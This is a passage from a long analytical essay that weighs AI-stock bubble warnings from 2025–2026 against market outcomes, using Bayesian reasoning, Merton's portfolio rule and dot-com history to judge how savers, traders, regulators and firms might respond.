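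Journalists wrote more about these companies as prices rose, but they seldom warned. Powell (2026) reports in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* that fewer than 10 percent of the articles used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and that the proportion did not increase after the crash began. Professional analysts seldom warned either. At the peak they expected these shares to return 52 percent over the next year, compared with about 35 percent for the average share, and only 7 percent of the forecasts were negative. Few investors bet against these shares, partly because borrowing them was expensive.

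According to the abstract, reprinted in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), "the most bullish forecasts predict the highest crash risk". To test this, the researchers also included booms that did not end in a crash. Powell reports that when analysts' forecasts of long-term profit growth were one standard deviation higher, the chance of a crash rose from 67 to 75 percent. This result fits well with the new study, whose index counts euphoria as well as alarm.

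Powell goes further and argues that danger increases as bubble warnings become rarer. The figures on press coverage can't support that, because they describe only shares that crashed. Suppose 8 percent of the articles about those shares mentioned a bubble. A mention would be a useful warning if the figure for similar shares that didn't crash was 2 percent, but worthless if it was also 8 percent. Powell's conclusion requires that figure to be higher than 8 percent, and Powell doesn't report it.

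Press coverage of a single company can also differ from coverage of the whole market. A reporter who covers one company writes mainly about its products and profits, while a complaint that all technology shares cost too much goes into a column about the market and may not name the company. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* gives an example from Stolborg and Greenwood's paper. By the time the share price of the internet company Yahoo collapsed, the proportion of articles treating it as a bubble was about half what it had been in 1997 and 1998. Yet journalists were still discussing a bubble in the market, and used the word "bubble" almost 6,000 times in 1999, according to a count by James Mackintosh of the *Wall Street Journal*.

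Investors' beliefs seem to differ less between single companies and the whole market. *Stock Price Booms and Expected Capital Gains* describes surveys in which investors expected higher returns when the whole market was expensive relative to its dividends. Much like the analysts who followed single companies, they were most hopeful at about the time they had most reason to worry. The case for listening to the press depends on journalists being less prone to this mistake than investors, at least when writing about the whole market.

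### Whether open talk of a bubble is reassuring

Cathie Wood, who runs the American fund manager ARK, is instead reassured that so many people worry about a bubble. A colleague of hers has said that a bubble is unlikely if everybody is asking about one. This argument has some logic, because frightened investors don't usually bid prices up to absurd levels.

Owen Lamont, who quotes both of them in his Acadian essay on bubble talk, thinks they have it backwards. People argued openly about speculation before the crashes of 1720, 1929 and 2000, so Lamont treats widespread talk of a bubble as a sign that one exists or is close. Investors can believe that shares are overpriced and still buy them because they expect prices to rise further, as the traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model do, and when they do, their worry doesn't hold prices down.

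Lamont's examples are weak evidence that open discussion is a sign of a bubble, because they all come from periods that ended badly, and Lamont says the essay isn't a rigorous statistical analysis. A test of the claim would also have to count the years when people talked about a bubble and nothing much happened. The Nasdaq regression includes such years, which makes it better evidence than a list of famous crashes, despite its small sample.

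Klement and Lamont mostly address different questions, although Klement's title seems to contradict Lamont. Klement writes about when a crash will come. Even among Stolborg and Greenwood's shares, all of which eventually lost half their value, a quarter took more than a year from the peak to do so. Lamont asks whether a bubble exists, and one of the essay's examples shows how much the answers can differ. At the end of March 2000, the *New York Times* reported that Franco Modigliani, a Nobel laureate in economics, believed there was a bubble and had begun selling shares about a year earlier. Anyone who sold a Nasdaq fund when he began selling had missed a gain of more than 80 percent by the time of the report. By October 2002, the index had fallen to less than half its level at the time of the sale.

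## Reading the AI-bubble coverage of 2025 and 2026

Central bankers, fund managers, academics and journalists have all warned about the price of AI shares since the autumn of 2025. Together the warnings look like overwhelming evidence, but some make no prediction that anyone could check, and others repeat one another. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Does the warning claim that prices are in a bubble, that a crash is near, or that returns will be weak?
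2. Over what period should it come true?
3. Does it add evidence, or does it repeat another report?
4. Is its source warning more than usual?

A bubble warning that gives no time frame can't be proved wrong, because every stock market falls sooner or later. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US securities regulator, told CNN in November 2026 that "It's already a bubble". *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying of the coming storm, "I can't say exactly when and how stormy". That is honest, but it means we can't judge whether his forecast was right.

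Coverage of the London and Cambridge study shows why the third question matters. Techkoll and 24 Канал retold other outlets' reports, and The Intellectualist took the lower estimates from the technology publication Computing. Someone who read all of these had seen only one piece of evidence. Repeating a story also takes very little work now that AI can write the article, as it did for Techkoll. If the economists scored press coverage from December 2026, part of the alarm they measured would come from reports on their own paper.

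The fourth question, which is the one the study asks, also applies to individual commentators. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a bubble at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. A permanent pessimist warns of a bubble in 95 percent of bubble months and 90 percent of normal ones, so a warning from this person multiplies the odds by 95/90 and raises the chance to 26 percent. A more selective commentator, who warns in 60 percent of bubble months and 15 percent of normal ones, multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the chance to 57 percent.

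Futurism, which published Wilkins's article, is closer to the pessimist. Below the article, it links to eight more of its own, all with "bubble" in the headline. Fortune ran at least four headlines about market exuberance, bubbles or a possible downturn in just over three weeks of May and June 2026, so readers learned very little from another one that summer.

### Three warnings in one week

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the British financial system. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), published on 8 October, states that "the risk of a sharp market correction has increased" and that share valuations appear "stretched" on a number of measures. Reuters' *Markets face 'sharp correction' if mood sours on AI or Fed freedom* (2025) reports that American valuations were similar, on some measures, to those near the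 peak of the dot-com bubble.

The committee claimed that prices were high and that a fall had become more likely, but it didn't say when a fall would come or how large the risk was. It said it was more worried than in June, and it had found that the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets had shrunk further since its meeting that month. If the chance of a major crash within six months had risen from 6 percent to 9 percent, the committee would have been right to report the increase, even though a crash would still have been unlikely.

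Journalists quickly made the warning stronger. The full headline of TechRadar's *Alarms bells ring as Bank of England warns of ‘sharp market correction’* ends with "when AI bubble bursts", which turns a risk into a certainty. Landoni and Wang point out in *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?* that Goldman Sachs International published a report in London on the same day as the Bank and concluded that there was no bubble yet. The same four questions apply to reassurance, and "yet" is as vague about timing as "sooner or later".

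The International Monetary Fund followed with its own warning on 14 October. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted it as saying that its valuation models showed "risk asset prices are well above fundamentals", which made disorderly falls more likely "when adverse shocks occur". Prices well above fundamentals are close to the definition of a bubble, but the warning about falls applies only if a shock arrives. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) finds that valuations had returned to stretched levels since the previous edition in April.

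The Fund's warning added less evidence than an independent one would have, because the Fund and the Bank were looking at many of the same share prices. Suppose the chance of a bubble is 25 percent and one warning doubles the odds, which raises the chance to 40 percent. A second warning would raise it to 57 percent if it were independent, but would leave it near 40 percent if it relied on the same ratio of prices to profits as the first.

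Bank of America published its monthly survey of fund managers on the same day. In the survey, 54 percent said that AI shares were in a bubble and 38 percent said they weren't, according to *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A month earlier, 41 percent had said there was a bubble. The survey clearly answers the fourth question, because Bank of America asked fund managers the same thing in both months and the share who saw a bubble rose by 13 points. It is weaker on the third, because fund managers read the same newspapers as everyone else, and the coverage may have influenced their answers.

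Many of those managers kept holding the shares. In October 2026, a year after a majority had called AI shares a bubble, the percentage of managers holding more technology stocks than their benchmark index was still 37 points higher than the percentage holding less, according to survey figures in Lichtenberg. Traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model likewise keep holding shares they believe are overpriced. The gap fell to 12 points in November, the biggest one-month drop since June 2006. That precedent is not alarming, since the Nasdaq rose by about 20 percent in the year after June 2006.

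### Warnings in the second half of 2026

On 17 August 2026 economists at the European Central Bank published research arguing that AI shares are likely to fall whether or not they are in a bubble. InvestmentNews' *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026) describes their two models. In one, overconfident investors push prices higher than any realistic future could justify, and prices drop when that confidence fades. In the other, prices fall even though investors have made no mistake.

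The second model resembles Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi's theory in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). For example, if a share will pay a dividend of 1 next year and investors require a return of 8 percent, its value is 1 divided by the gap between 8 percent and the dividend's growth rate.

1. Nobody knows whether the dividend will grow by 1 percent or 5 percent a year. The share is worth 1 / 0.07, or 14.3, in the first case and 1 / 0.03, or 33.3, in the second. If the two are equally likely, the price is 23.8. With certain growth of 3 percent it would be only 20, so the uncertainty itself makes the share more valuable.
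2. The technology succeeds, and the price climbs towards 33.3.
3. By now the whole economy depends on the technology, so investors can no longer escape its risks by owning other kinds of shares. They require 10 percent instead of 8, and the price becomes 1 / (0.10 − 0.05), or 20.

The share price has fallen 40 percent from its high, even though the technology succeeded as fully as the optimists hoped. A boom followed by a crash therefore does not prove that there was a bubble.

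The ECB economists make the second claim, about a fall in prices, and deliberately leave the first one open. They offer an argument more than new data, and InvestmentNews gives no date for the fall. They expect the fall to be worse because central banks have less room to soften it than they had after the dot-com crash, and because funds that face a rush of withdrawals have to sell shares at any price.

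In September some journalists suggested that the decline had begun. CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that some Wall Street analysts thought the long rise was ending. Of these warnings, it comes closest to claiming that a fall is near, but its evidence is other people's opinions.

Owen Lamont's 70 percent estimate, published on 18 November, does well on the fourth question because Lamont had said in January that there was no AI bubble. Lamont looks for four signs: overvaluation, bubble beliefs, inflows of new money and heavy issuance (companies selling new shares). In January only issuance was missing. Lamont treats executives as the "smart money", who know their own companies best and like to sell shares when the price is too high. Greenwood, Shleifer and You's research on industry booms supports including issuance, since heavy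 issuance helped to predict which booms would end in a crash.

By Lamont's count, American companies issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in the year to 12 November 2026, equal to 3.1 percent of the market's total value, after buying back a net $69 billion the year before. But $2.2 trillion of that is SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which went public in June. Lamont counts it at its full market value. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about a quarter of one percent of the market. Lamont told Lichtenberg that one company isn't enough to make a wave of issuance, and that the case for a bubble is "not a slam dunk". Companies may also be selling shares simply to pay for data centres.

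Lamont named some events that would confirm a bubble, including a successful stock market debut by the AI developer Anthropic and a wave of hundreds of smaller debuts. Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion on the day Lichtenberg's article appeared. Later that week its shares dropped 12 percent in a day, Landymore reports, and the Nasdaq lost 3.7 percent. By Lamont's criteria, a failed debut would make a bubble less certain because it would mean that buyers had become choosy.

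### What the Nasdaq did after each warning

The Nasdaq closed at 24,315 on 5 November 2026, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The record was therefore about 27,600, and the index was no higher than that on any other date in the table. On 4 December the index was at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

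| Date | Who warned | Nasdaq at the time | 12 months later | Change by 4 December 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | Bank of England | 23,043 | At most 27,600, a gain of up to 20 percent | Up 5 percent | Early |
| 14 October 2025 | IMF | 22,522 | At most 27,600, a gain of up to 23 percent | Up 7 percent | Early |
| 14 October 2025 | Fund managers | 22,522 | At most 27,600, a gain of up to 23 percent | Up 7 percent | Undecided |
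| 17 August 2026 | ECB economists | At most 27,600 | August 2027 | Down 12 percent at worst | Undecided |
| September 2026 | Analysts quoted by CBS News | At most 27,600 | September 2027 | Down 12 percent at worst | Right about a fall, but slightly early |
| 18 November 2026 | Lamont | At most 27,600 | November 2027 | Down 12 percent at worst | Undecided |

Neither the Bank nor the IMF predicted a fall by any date, so calling their warnings "early" is generous. The word describes the result for an investor who treated the warnings as a signal to sell. Someone who sold on 8 October 2025 missed a gain of up to 20 percent, three quarters of which later disappeared.

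The Nasdaq's return in the first year after the Bank's warning was probably not weak. To return less than its 12 percent average, the index would have had to be under 25,800 on 8 October 2026, more than 6 percent below the record it set that month. The two-year return could still be weak, because an average gain would require the index to rise from 23,043 to about 28,900 by October 2027, almost 20 percent above its level on 4 December 2026.

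The fund managers and Lamont said only that there was a bubble, and one year's return is not enough to tell whether they were right. The analysts who gave their warning in September had the best timing. The Nasdaq set its record within weeks of that warning and then fell by about an eighth, although one good call by unnamed analysts is weak evidence of skill.

### 97 percent, 40 percent and 40 percent

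The study's dynamic factor model put the chance of a bubble at 97 percent for September 2026, while the two alternatives each put it at about 40 percent. Headlines mostly used the 97 percent figure, although Sputnik calls it the most pessimistic estimate and says it isn't a consensus among researchers.

The average of the three forecasts is (97 + 40 + 40) / 3, or 59 percent. Other simple methods are just as defensible and give different results. The median is 40 percent, and averaging the log-odds, which gives more weight to confident forecasts, produces 71 percent.

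The two lower readings aren't evidence against a bubble, since Techkoll describes them as far above the historical average. Suppose that 10 percent of all months are bubble months and that the three models are independent and well calibrated. A reading of 40 percent is then evidence for a bubble, because it is four times the base rate. Bayes's rule would combine the three readings into a probability of 99.9 percent, which is higher than the highest reading alone. But the models are far from independent, since all three use scores from the same articles, so 99.9 percent is no more believable than 59.

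Each model's record would be much more useful than any average, because it would show how often past months with a similar reading were really part of a bubble. In the table below, the same readings lead to very different probabilities under three invented records.

| Model and reading | If readings are accurate | If the factor model overstates and the others understate | If all three overstate |
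|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model, 97 percent | 97 percent | 50 percent | 35 percent |
| First alternative, 40 percent | 40 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Second alternative, 40 percent | 40 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Average | 59 percent | 70 percent | 25 percent |

The only past reading in the news reports is the factor model's 92 percent at the dot-com peak. Knowing the alternatives' readings from early 2000 would help a great deal in interpreting today's 40 percent. If they reached 45 percent then, 40 percent is near the top of their range. If they reached 90 percent, today's coverage is much milder by their measure.

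The comparison between 97 and 92 percent can also mislead. In odds, 97 percent is about 32 to 1 and 92 percent is 11.5 to 1, which makes the 2026 reading seem nearly three times as strong. But at that end of the scale, a small change in the coverage, or in how the economists extended the index beyond 2013, could account for the difference. Both figures express confidence that a bubble exists, so the higher one doesn't imply a larger bubble.

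The index reading may also reflect concerns other than AI. Techkoll quotes the economists' concern that the rapid rise in AI shares, together with huge spending on data centres, partly reflects speculation. But their index draws on financial coverage in general, and journalists had many other things to worry about in 2026. One of Fortune's June headlines put the AI bubble alongside war with Iran and rising interest rates.

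### Does the autumn 2026 fall confirm the study?

The order of events gives the study some support. The reading is for September, and the Nasdaq peaked in October and was about 12 percent lower by early November. But investors could not have used the reading, because Grotteria and Othen did not publicise it until 25 November, nearly three weeks after the steepest day of the fall.

It is harder to establish when the economists calculated the estimate, because news reports give the month it covers but not the date of the calculation. The data most likely end in September, since the economists would probably have reported a later month if they had had the articles for it. The calculation could date from early October, before technology shares fell, or from November, when the drop was well known. The September articles would be the same either way, but the researchers' choices might differ, since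 someone who has just watched technology shares fall may be more inclined to emphasize the most alarming model. The earliest dated version of the paper would settle this if it already contained all three readings.

Even a reading fixed in September would gain only modest support from the Nasdaq's fall, because the shorter of the study's forecast periods, 12 months, doesn't end until September 2027. In the earlier example with an 11 percent R-squared, the expected return was 12 percent a year in ordinary times and about −5 percent after a very strong warning, and yearly returns had a standard deviation of about 25 points. Because the Nasdaq set a record in October, it can't have fallen by more than about 12 percent in the ten weeks or so between the end of September and 4 December. In that example, a fall that large would be only 1.4 times as likely after a very strong warning as in ordinary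 times, so it would raise a 50 percent belief in the study's result to 58 percent.

Falls of this size are also fairly common. The Nasdaq lost 13 percent in the summer of 2024 and 24 percent between December 2024 and April 2025, and it set new records after both declines.

Share prices also fell for other reasons. The sharpest drop came in the week of the US midterm elections, when investors worried that the victorious Democrats would slow the construction of data centres. According to Landymore, Google had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after its search advertising grew more slowly than expected. Bad news like this can end a bubble, but it can also lower the price of shares that were never overpriced. In the ECB economists' rational model, prices fall even without a bubble or bad news about the technology.

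### Evidence that doesn't come from the press

Basele and colleagues looked for a bubble in share prices instead of articles. Their June 2026 paper found the clearest signs in a few companies such as Nvidia, and warned that owners of index funds may be less diversified than they think. Two of the three, Phillips and Shi, helped to develop the standard test for this kind of exuberance. In its simplest form it fits the equation

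y(t) = μ + ρ · y(t − 1) + ε(t)

to the logarithm of a share price, or to the ratio of the price to dividends or profits. In normal times ρ is about 1, so each month's level is the previous level plus a random step. If ρ is above 1, growth feeds on itself. With ρ at 1.02, a gap of 50 above the normal level becomes 51 after one month and 63 after a year. Researchers repeat the estimate over many stretches of time and look for those in which ρ is clearly above 1.

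This test is a useful check because it doesn't depend on how a magazine writes or on what a language model remembers. Its weakness is that profits can accelerate too, so a share whose owners correctly foresee a surge in profits may look just like a bubble unless the researchers measure those expected profits well. Nvidia's profits did grow extraordinarily fast. Its shares later fell by nearly half, while the Nasdaq lost about an eighth. That fits the paper's finding that the exuberance was concentrated in a few stocks, but it would also fit a change in what investors expect Nvidia to earn.

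Revenue is a more encouraging sign. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, published by the newsletter Exponential View, the analysts Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. So far, AI companies haven't built ahead of paying customers, as companies did in past busts. Landoni and Wang recount an earlier, much less favourable calculation by the investor Harris Kupperman. He spread about $400 billion of spending in 2025 over ten years and compared the resulting cost of $40 billion a year with AI revenues of only $15 billion to $20 billion.

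The surplus could disappear quickly, though. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. If today's costs are 100 and revenue is 143, revenue would have to multiply by 2.7 over two years, to about 385, to match costs. Growth of 50 percent a year would cover 84 percent of those costs, and growth of 30 percent would cover 63 percent. Companies can still cancel some of their chip orders, which would reduce the costs.

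Warren and Gildea also give a base rate for busts. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical build-out, such as British bicycle factories in the 1890s and American nuclear plants in the 1970s. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. The 75 percent figure doesn't indicate when a bust might come. It may also be too high for AI if revenue does set this boom apart, or too low because AI shares some traits with past busts, including heavy borrowing.

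### Useful technology, expensive shares

Munchau (2026), in *What the AI doomsters get wrong*, argues against betting on a crash. On 9 November, Munchau put the Nasdaq's fall at 4.8 percent, called it "a correction, not a crash", and noted that the index was still up substantially over five years. The one-day drop on 5 November was 5.5 percent, so the 4.8 percent figure may cover the whole week. Munchau also argues that nobody can un-invent AI, that competition with China will stop America from abandoning it, and that it is plainly useful. Munchau used two AI systems to build, overnight, a media app that would otherwise have cost a fortune.

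The point about size is right, and "crash" was the wrong word for what had happened by then. The five-year comparison is weaker. The Nasdaq had risen by about half since November 2021, or about 9 percent a year, but someone who bought at the record in October 2026 got none of that gain. The usefulness of AI is also weak evidence of whether AI shares are cheap or expensive.

For example, suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and its shares are worth $600 billion, or 60 times its profits. Over the next ten years its products succeed and its profits quadruple to $40 billion. By then it is a mature business, and investors pay a more normal 20 times profits, so the shares are worth $800 billion. Even though its profits quadrupled, shareholders have earned only about 3 percent a year, apart from any dividends.

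Landoni and Wang make a related distinction between investors paying too much for AI shares and companies spending too much on AI infrastructure. Either can happen without the other. Microsoft or Amazon might waste billions on data centres while their shares are reasonably priced, because investors already expect some waste. Investors might also overpay for shares in the companies that own the data centres, even if every data centre pays for itself. Warren and Gildea's figures concern the spending, and the tests by Basele and colleagues concern share prices, so they don't contradict each other.

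Some of those who expect a fall also think highly of the technology. The economists behind the press study stress AI's enormous potential to raise productivity, according to 中财网, and say investors are still working out what it is worth. The investment firm GMO (2026) wrote in January that innovations as amazing as AI had gone through bubbles and busts before they matured. The internet followed that course. Cisco, which makes equipment that carries internet traffic, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. Its yearly sales tripled over the next 25 years, but its share price didn't pass its old peak until December 2025.

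## What an unusually strong warning justifies doing

An investor who expects stocks to return less than usual over the next year or two could sell all, some or none of them. In 1969 Robert Merton worked out how much of a person's savings should be in stocks, given the expected return and the risk.

### Merton's rule

In its simplest form the rule is

share of savings in stocks = (μ − r) / (γ · σ²)

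where μ is the expected return on stocks, r is the return on cash and σ is volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. The last term, γ, is the investor's risk aversion. Someone with a risk aversion of 3 would give up about 6 percent of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 20 percent.

With a risk aversion of 3, volatility of 18 percent and stocks expected to beat cash by 5 percentage points a year, the share of wealth to hold in stocks is 0.05 / (3 × 0.18²), or 51 percent. If a warning lowers the expected advantage to 2 points, the share drops to 21 percent. A person with $100,000 would move about $31,000 from stocks to cash but keep about $21,000 in stocks, because even a small expected advantage over cash justifies taking some risk.

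A warning can justify selling some stocks even if it doesn't help predict their average return, because the right amount to hold also depends on volatility. Goetzmann and colleagues found that booms precede bigger swings in both directions. If volatility rose from 18 to 22 percent and the expected advantage of stocks stayed at 5 points, the share to hold in stocks would fall to 34 percent.

Holding the wrong share of savings in stocks does surprisingly little harm. Staying at 51 percent when the right share is 21 percent is as harmful as losing 0.46 percent of one's savings a year, or $460 on $100,000. Selling down to 21 percent in response to a false warning does the same harm. Taxes on the sale can easily outweigh the benefit of a correct warning. If half of the $31,000 in stock sold is profit and the tax rate is 15 percent, the tax is about $2,300, which is five times the yearly benefit,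 and the forecast covers only a year or two. Some of that tax would be due later anyway, but a saver who can sell within a tax-free account still has a much better reason to act.

### Allowing for doubt about the forecast

The drop from 51 to 21 percent applies only if the investor is certain that the lower forecast is right. An investor who is unsure should average the two forecasts, weighting each by how likely it is to be right.

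| Chance that the lower forecast is right | Expected advantage over cash | Share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 51 percent |
| One third | 4 points | 41 percent |
| One half | 3.5 points | 36 percent |
| Certain | 2 points | 21 percent |

About a third of recently published predictors held up when Goyal, Welch and Zafirov re-examined them. An investor who gives the bubble index the same chance of holding up would sell $10,000 of stocks instead of $31,000.

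Doubt about the estimate matters even more for the Nasdaq, where each standard deviation increase in the warning index predicted returns about 8 points lower. Suppose cash pays 4 percent and the Nasdaq returns 12 percent on average, with volatility of 25 percent. In an ordinary month, Merton's rule puts 43 percent of savings in the Nasdaq. After a reading two standard deviations above average, the estimate taken at face value changes that share to −46 percent, and few people would bet nearly half of their savings on a fall based on 42 years of data.

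Statisticians deal with this by shrinking a noisy estimate towards what they believed beforehand:

shrunk effect = estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the estimate, about 3.7 points, and τ measures how large an effect seemed plausible in advance. An investor who would be surprised by an effect of more than 4 points might set τ at 2. The estimate then shrinks from 8.3 points to 1.9, and the same strong warning lowers the portfolio's share in technology stocks from 43 to 23 percent, which is still a large sale.

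### Selling in December 1996

The Nasdaq's path after Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech shows what acting early would have cost. The index closed at about 1,300 on the day of the speech, 5 December 1996, peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000 and fell to its low of 1,114 on 9 October 2002. The table compares three investors who each had 100 in a Nasdaq fund on the day of the speech. It ignores dividends and assumes cash earned 4.5 percent a year, roughly what short-term American government debt paid.

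| Decision in December 1996 | March 2000 | October 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything in the fund | 388 | 86 |
| Sell everything | 115 | 129 |
| Sell half, then restore the even split at each year's end | 225 | 122 |

At the peak, the investor who sold everything had 273 less than the one who held on, and at the low, 43 more. But the Nasdaq didn't fall clearly behind cash until September 2001, so selling looked like a mistake for most of nearly five years.

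At its low, the index was 14 percent below its level on the day of the 1996 speech. People often cite the 78 percent fall from the peak as the loss that early sellers escaped, but most of that fall reversed gains that a seller in 1996 never had.

The third investor restored the even split by selling some shares after each good year, including after the enormous gain of 1999, and by the low had only 7 less than the investor who sold everything. The result could have been worse if the good and bad years had come in a different order. Still, selling only some shares limited the regret of either selling too early or holding too long, which matters when nobody knows how long a boom will last.

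### Professionals who bet against the boom or joined it

Betting on a fall can cost a saver far more than the gains missed by selling early. In early 1999 Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, bet against internet shares and lost several hundred million dollars within months as they kept rising. He then bought technology shares and ended the year well ahead, but held too many of them when prices fell the following spring. By the end of April 2000 the fund was down about 22 percent for the year, and he left.

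Other hedge funds timed the technology bubble better. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined the quarterly filings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. Because the filings list only shares a manager owns, they also used the funds' returns to check for hidden bets against technology stocks, and found that such bets hadn't offset the funds' technology holdings. They chose the managers from lists published before 1998, so the sample doesn't favour firms that survived.

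A portfolio that copied the managers' technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5 percent a quarter, or 19 percent a year. The managers tended to sell individual stocks before their prices collapsed and buy others that were still rising. They showed no such skill outside technology, which suggests they were good at judging other buyers' excitement. The group's technology holdings peaked early, at the end of September 1999, and the Nasdaq rose another 84 percent after that.

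Investors who delay the correction of overpriced shares can therefore profit from the delay. But someone has to own the shares when the price falls. In *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu found that institutions sold heavily when technology shares turned in March 2000, while individuals, especially clients of discount brokers, bought faster than before. An ordinary saver who plans to hold shares during a bubble and sell in time is competing with the professionals who did so in 2000.

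### Whose decision is it?

For a long-term saver, the expected return matters more than the chance of a crash. Someone who will keep paying into a pension for 25 years can wait for prices to recover after a crash, and can buy at lower prices in the meantime. The chance of a crash matters more to people close to retirement, who must sell soon and can't wait for a recovery. It also matters more to people who work at AI companies, because they could lose their jobs and their savings at the same time.

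Savers can also reduce their risk by spreading their money more widely. Landoni and Wang (2025, since updated) recommend this in *AI Bubble* to anyone worried about a bubble. One of them, as a new high-school graduate, put a small fortune into a single internet share just before the dot-com crash and lost nearly all of it. They calculate that the same money in an S&P 500 fund would have gained about 400 percent by late 2025, or almost 7 percent a year, despite the bad timing. More recently, an index of semiconductor shares had fallen about 24 percent from its June high by 19 October 2026, but the S&P 500 was still up for the year.

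Landoni and Wang also note that in October 2026 the S&P 500 traded at 41 times its average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years, which is very high by historical standards. A saver who has already sold some shares for that reason shouldn't make another full cut in response to press warnings, because the warnings partly reflect the same prices.

The chance of a severe fall matters more to a trader who has borrowed money, because a fall can force a sale. Suppose a trader puts in 100, borrows another 100 and buys shares worth 200, and the broker requires the trader's own money to make up at least a quarter of the position. If prices fall by a third, the shares are worth 133 and the trader's part is 33, just under a quarter. Unless the trader adds money, the broker can sell the shares, and the trader then misses any recovery. If the Nasdaq estimate is right, the chance of losing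 at least a third in a year rises from about 3 percent to 11 percent after a very strong warning. Even half that figure would be a good reason to borrow less.

Traders who bet on a fall have the opposite problem. A bet of 100 against the Nasdaq at the start of 1999 would have lost 86 by the end of the year. Landoni and Wang advise investors not to rush into such bets, and cite Michael Burry, who became famous for foreseeing the American mortgage collapse of 2007. By the time filings revealed his bets against Nvidia and the software company Palantir in 2025, his fund had already closed. A warning of weak returns is little help to these traders, because they could be right about the next two years and still run out of money in the first six months.

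A company that depends on AI investment should also worry more about a severe fall, mainly because its customers might spend less. Suppose a firm that makes cooling equipment has yearly sales of 100 and costs of 90, of which 70 are fixed. Data centre operators account for 60 of its sales. If they cut their orders by 30 percent, sales drop to 82 but costs drop only to about 86, so a profit of 10 becomes a loss of about 4. A few years of dull share prices need not have this effect if customers keep building.

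Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have so far been building faster. They spent about $411 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025 and planned to spend $720 billion to $745 billion in 2026, according to Landoni and Wang. The press study tests whether warnings predict share returns, not orders for cooling equipment. The cooling-equipment supplier would learn more from its customers' spending plans and how easily they can borrow.

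A financial regulator has little reason to care whether shareholders earn 2 percent or 8 percent. It worries about a fall severe enough to bring down lenders, and whether a fall does that depends heavily on who has borrowed. The dot-com crash wiped out an estimated $5 trillion of market value, according to The Intellectualist, but it didn't cause an American banking crisis. American subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit records, totaled only about $1.3 trillion in 2007, yet losses on them helped cause the worst crisis since the 1930s. Banks and other heavily indebted firms bore many of those losses.

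Debt is therefore the most worrying recent change for regulators. Landoni and Wang cite a *Financial Times* report that companies had issued about $466 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by October, compared with $101 billion in all of 2025. They recommend that policymakers watch who is exposed to these loans, particularly where repayment depends on optimistic forecasts of demand for computing. A strong press warning is a sensible reason to do this sooner, but a much weaker reason to "lean against" a bubble, which Fama called a common prescription in a Nobel lecture quoted by the Chicago Fed. Raising interest rates to bring down AI shares would also hurt housebuilders and car buyers, and many of the index's alarms would be false.

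### The school's advice to leaders

The headline of Grotteria and Othen's article for London Business School tells leaders to expect a collapse, but its summary line tells them only to prepare for a crash. The Intellectualist softened the advice to preparing for a "possible" collapse. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and preparing for a crash likewise requires different evidence from expecting one.

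Preparing for a crash is worthwhile when it costs less than the chance of a crash multiplied by the loss the preparation would prevent. The table applies this rule to three invented decisions at a medium-sized company over the next six months.

| Decision | Cost | Loss prevented if there is a crash | Worthwhile if the chance of a crash is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange a credit line before needing it | $0.2 million | $10 million | 2 percent |
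| Postpone some hiring | $1 million | $10 million | 10 percent |
| Cancel a new factory | $15 million | $40 million | 37.5 percent |

A crash followed within six months 5.7 percent of the time, so the credit line makes sense even when the press is calm. If alarmed coverage implied a 40 percent chance of a crash, correcting for exaggeration would lower it to about 14 percent. That is high enough to justify postponing the hiring but far too low to justify canceling the factory. A strong warning would therefore change only the hiring decision, and even that is a close call because the corrected chance could plausibly be as low as 9 percent.

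The study therefore supports the advice to prepare, as long as the preparations are cheap, though most of them would be sensible anyway. It doesn't support the headline, and the 97 percent doesn't belong in this calculation because it isn't a crash probability. The economists, as quoted by Wilkins, write only that the current readings "are at levels that historically have been associated with bubbles". A company that cancelled its factory on that basis could lose years of sales to a competitor that went ahead, much as someone who sold stocks in 1996 missed the next three years of gains.
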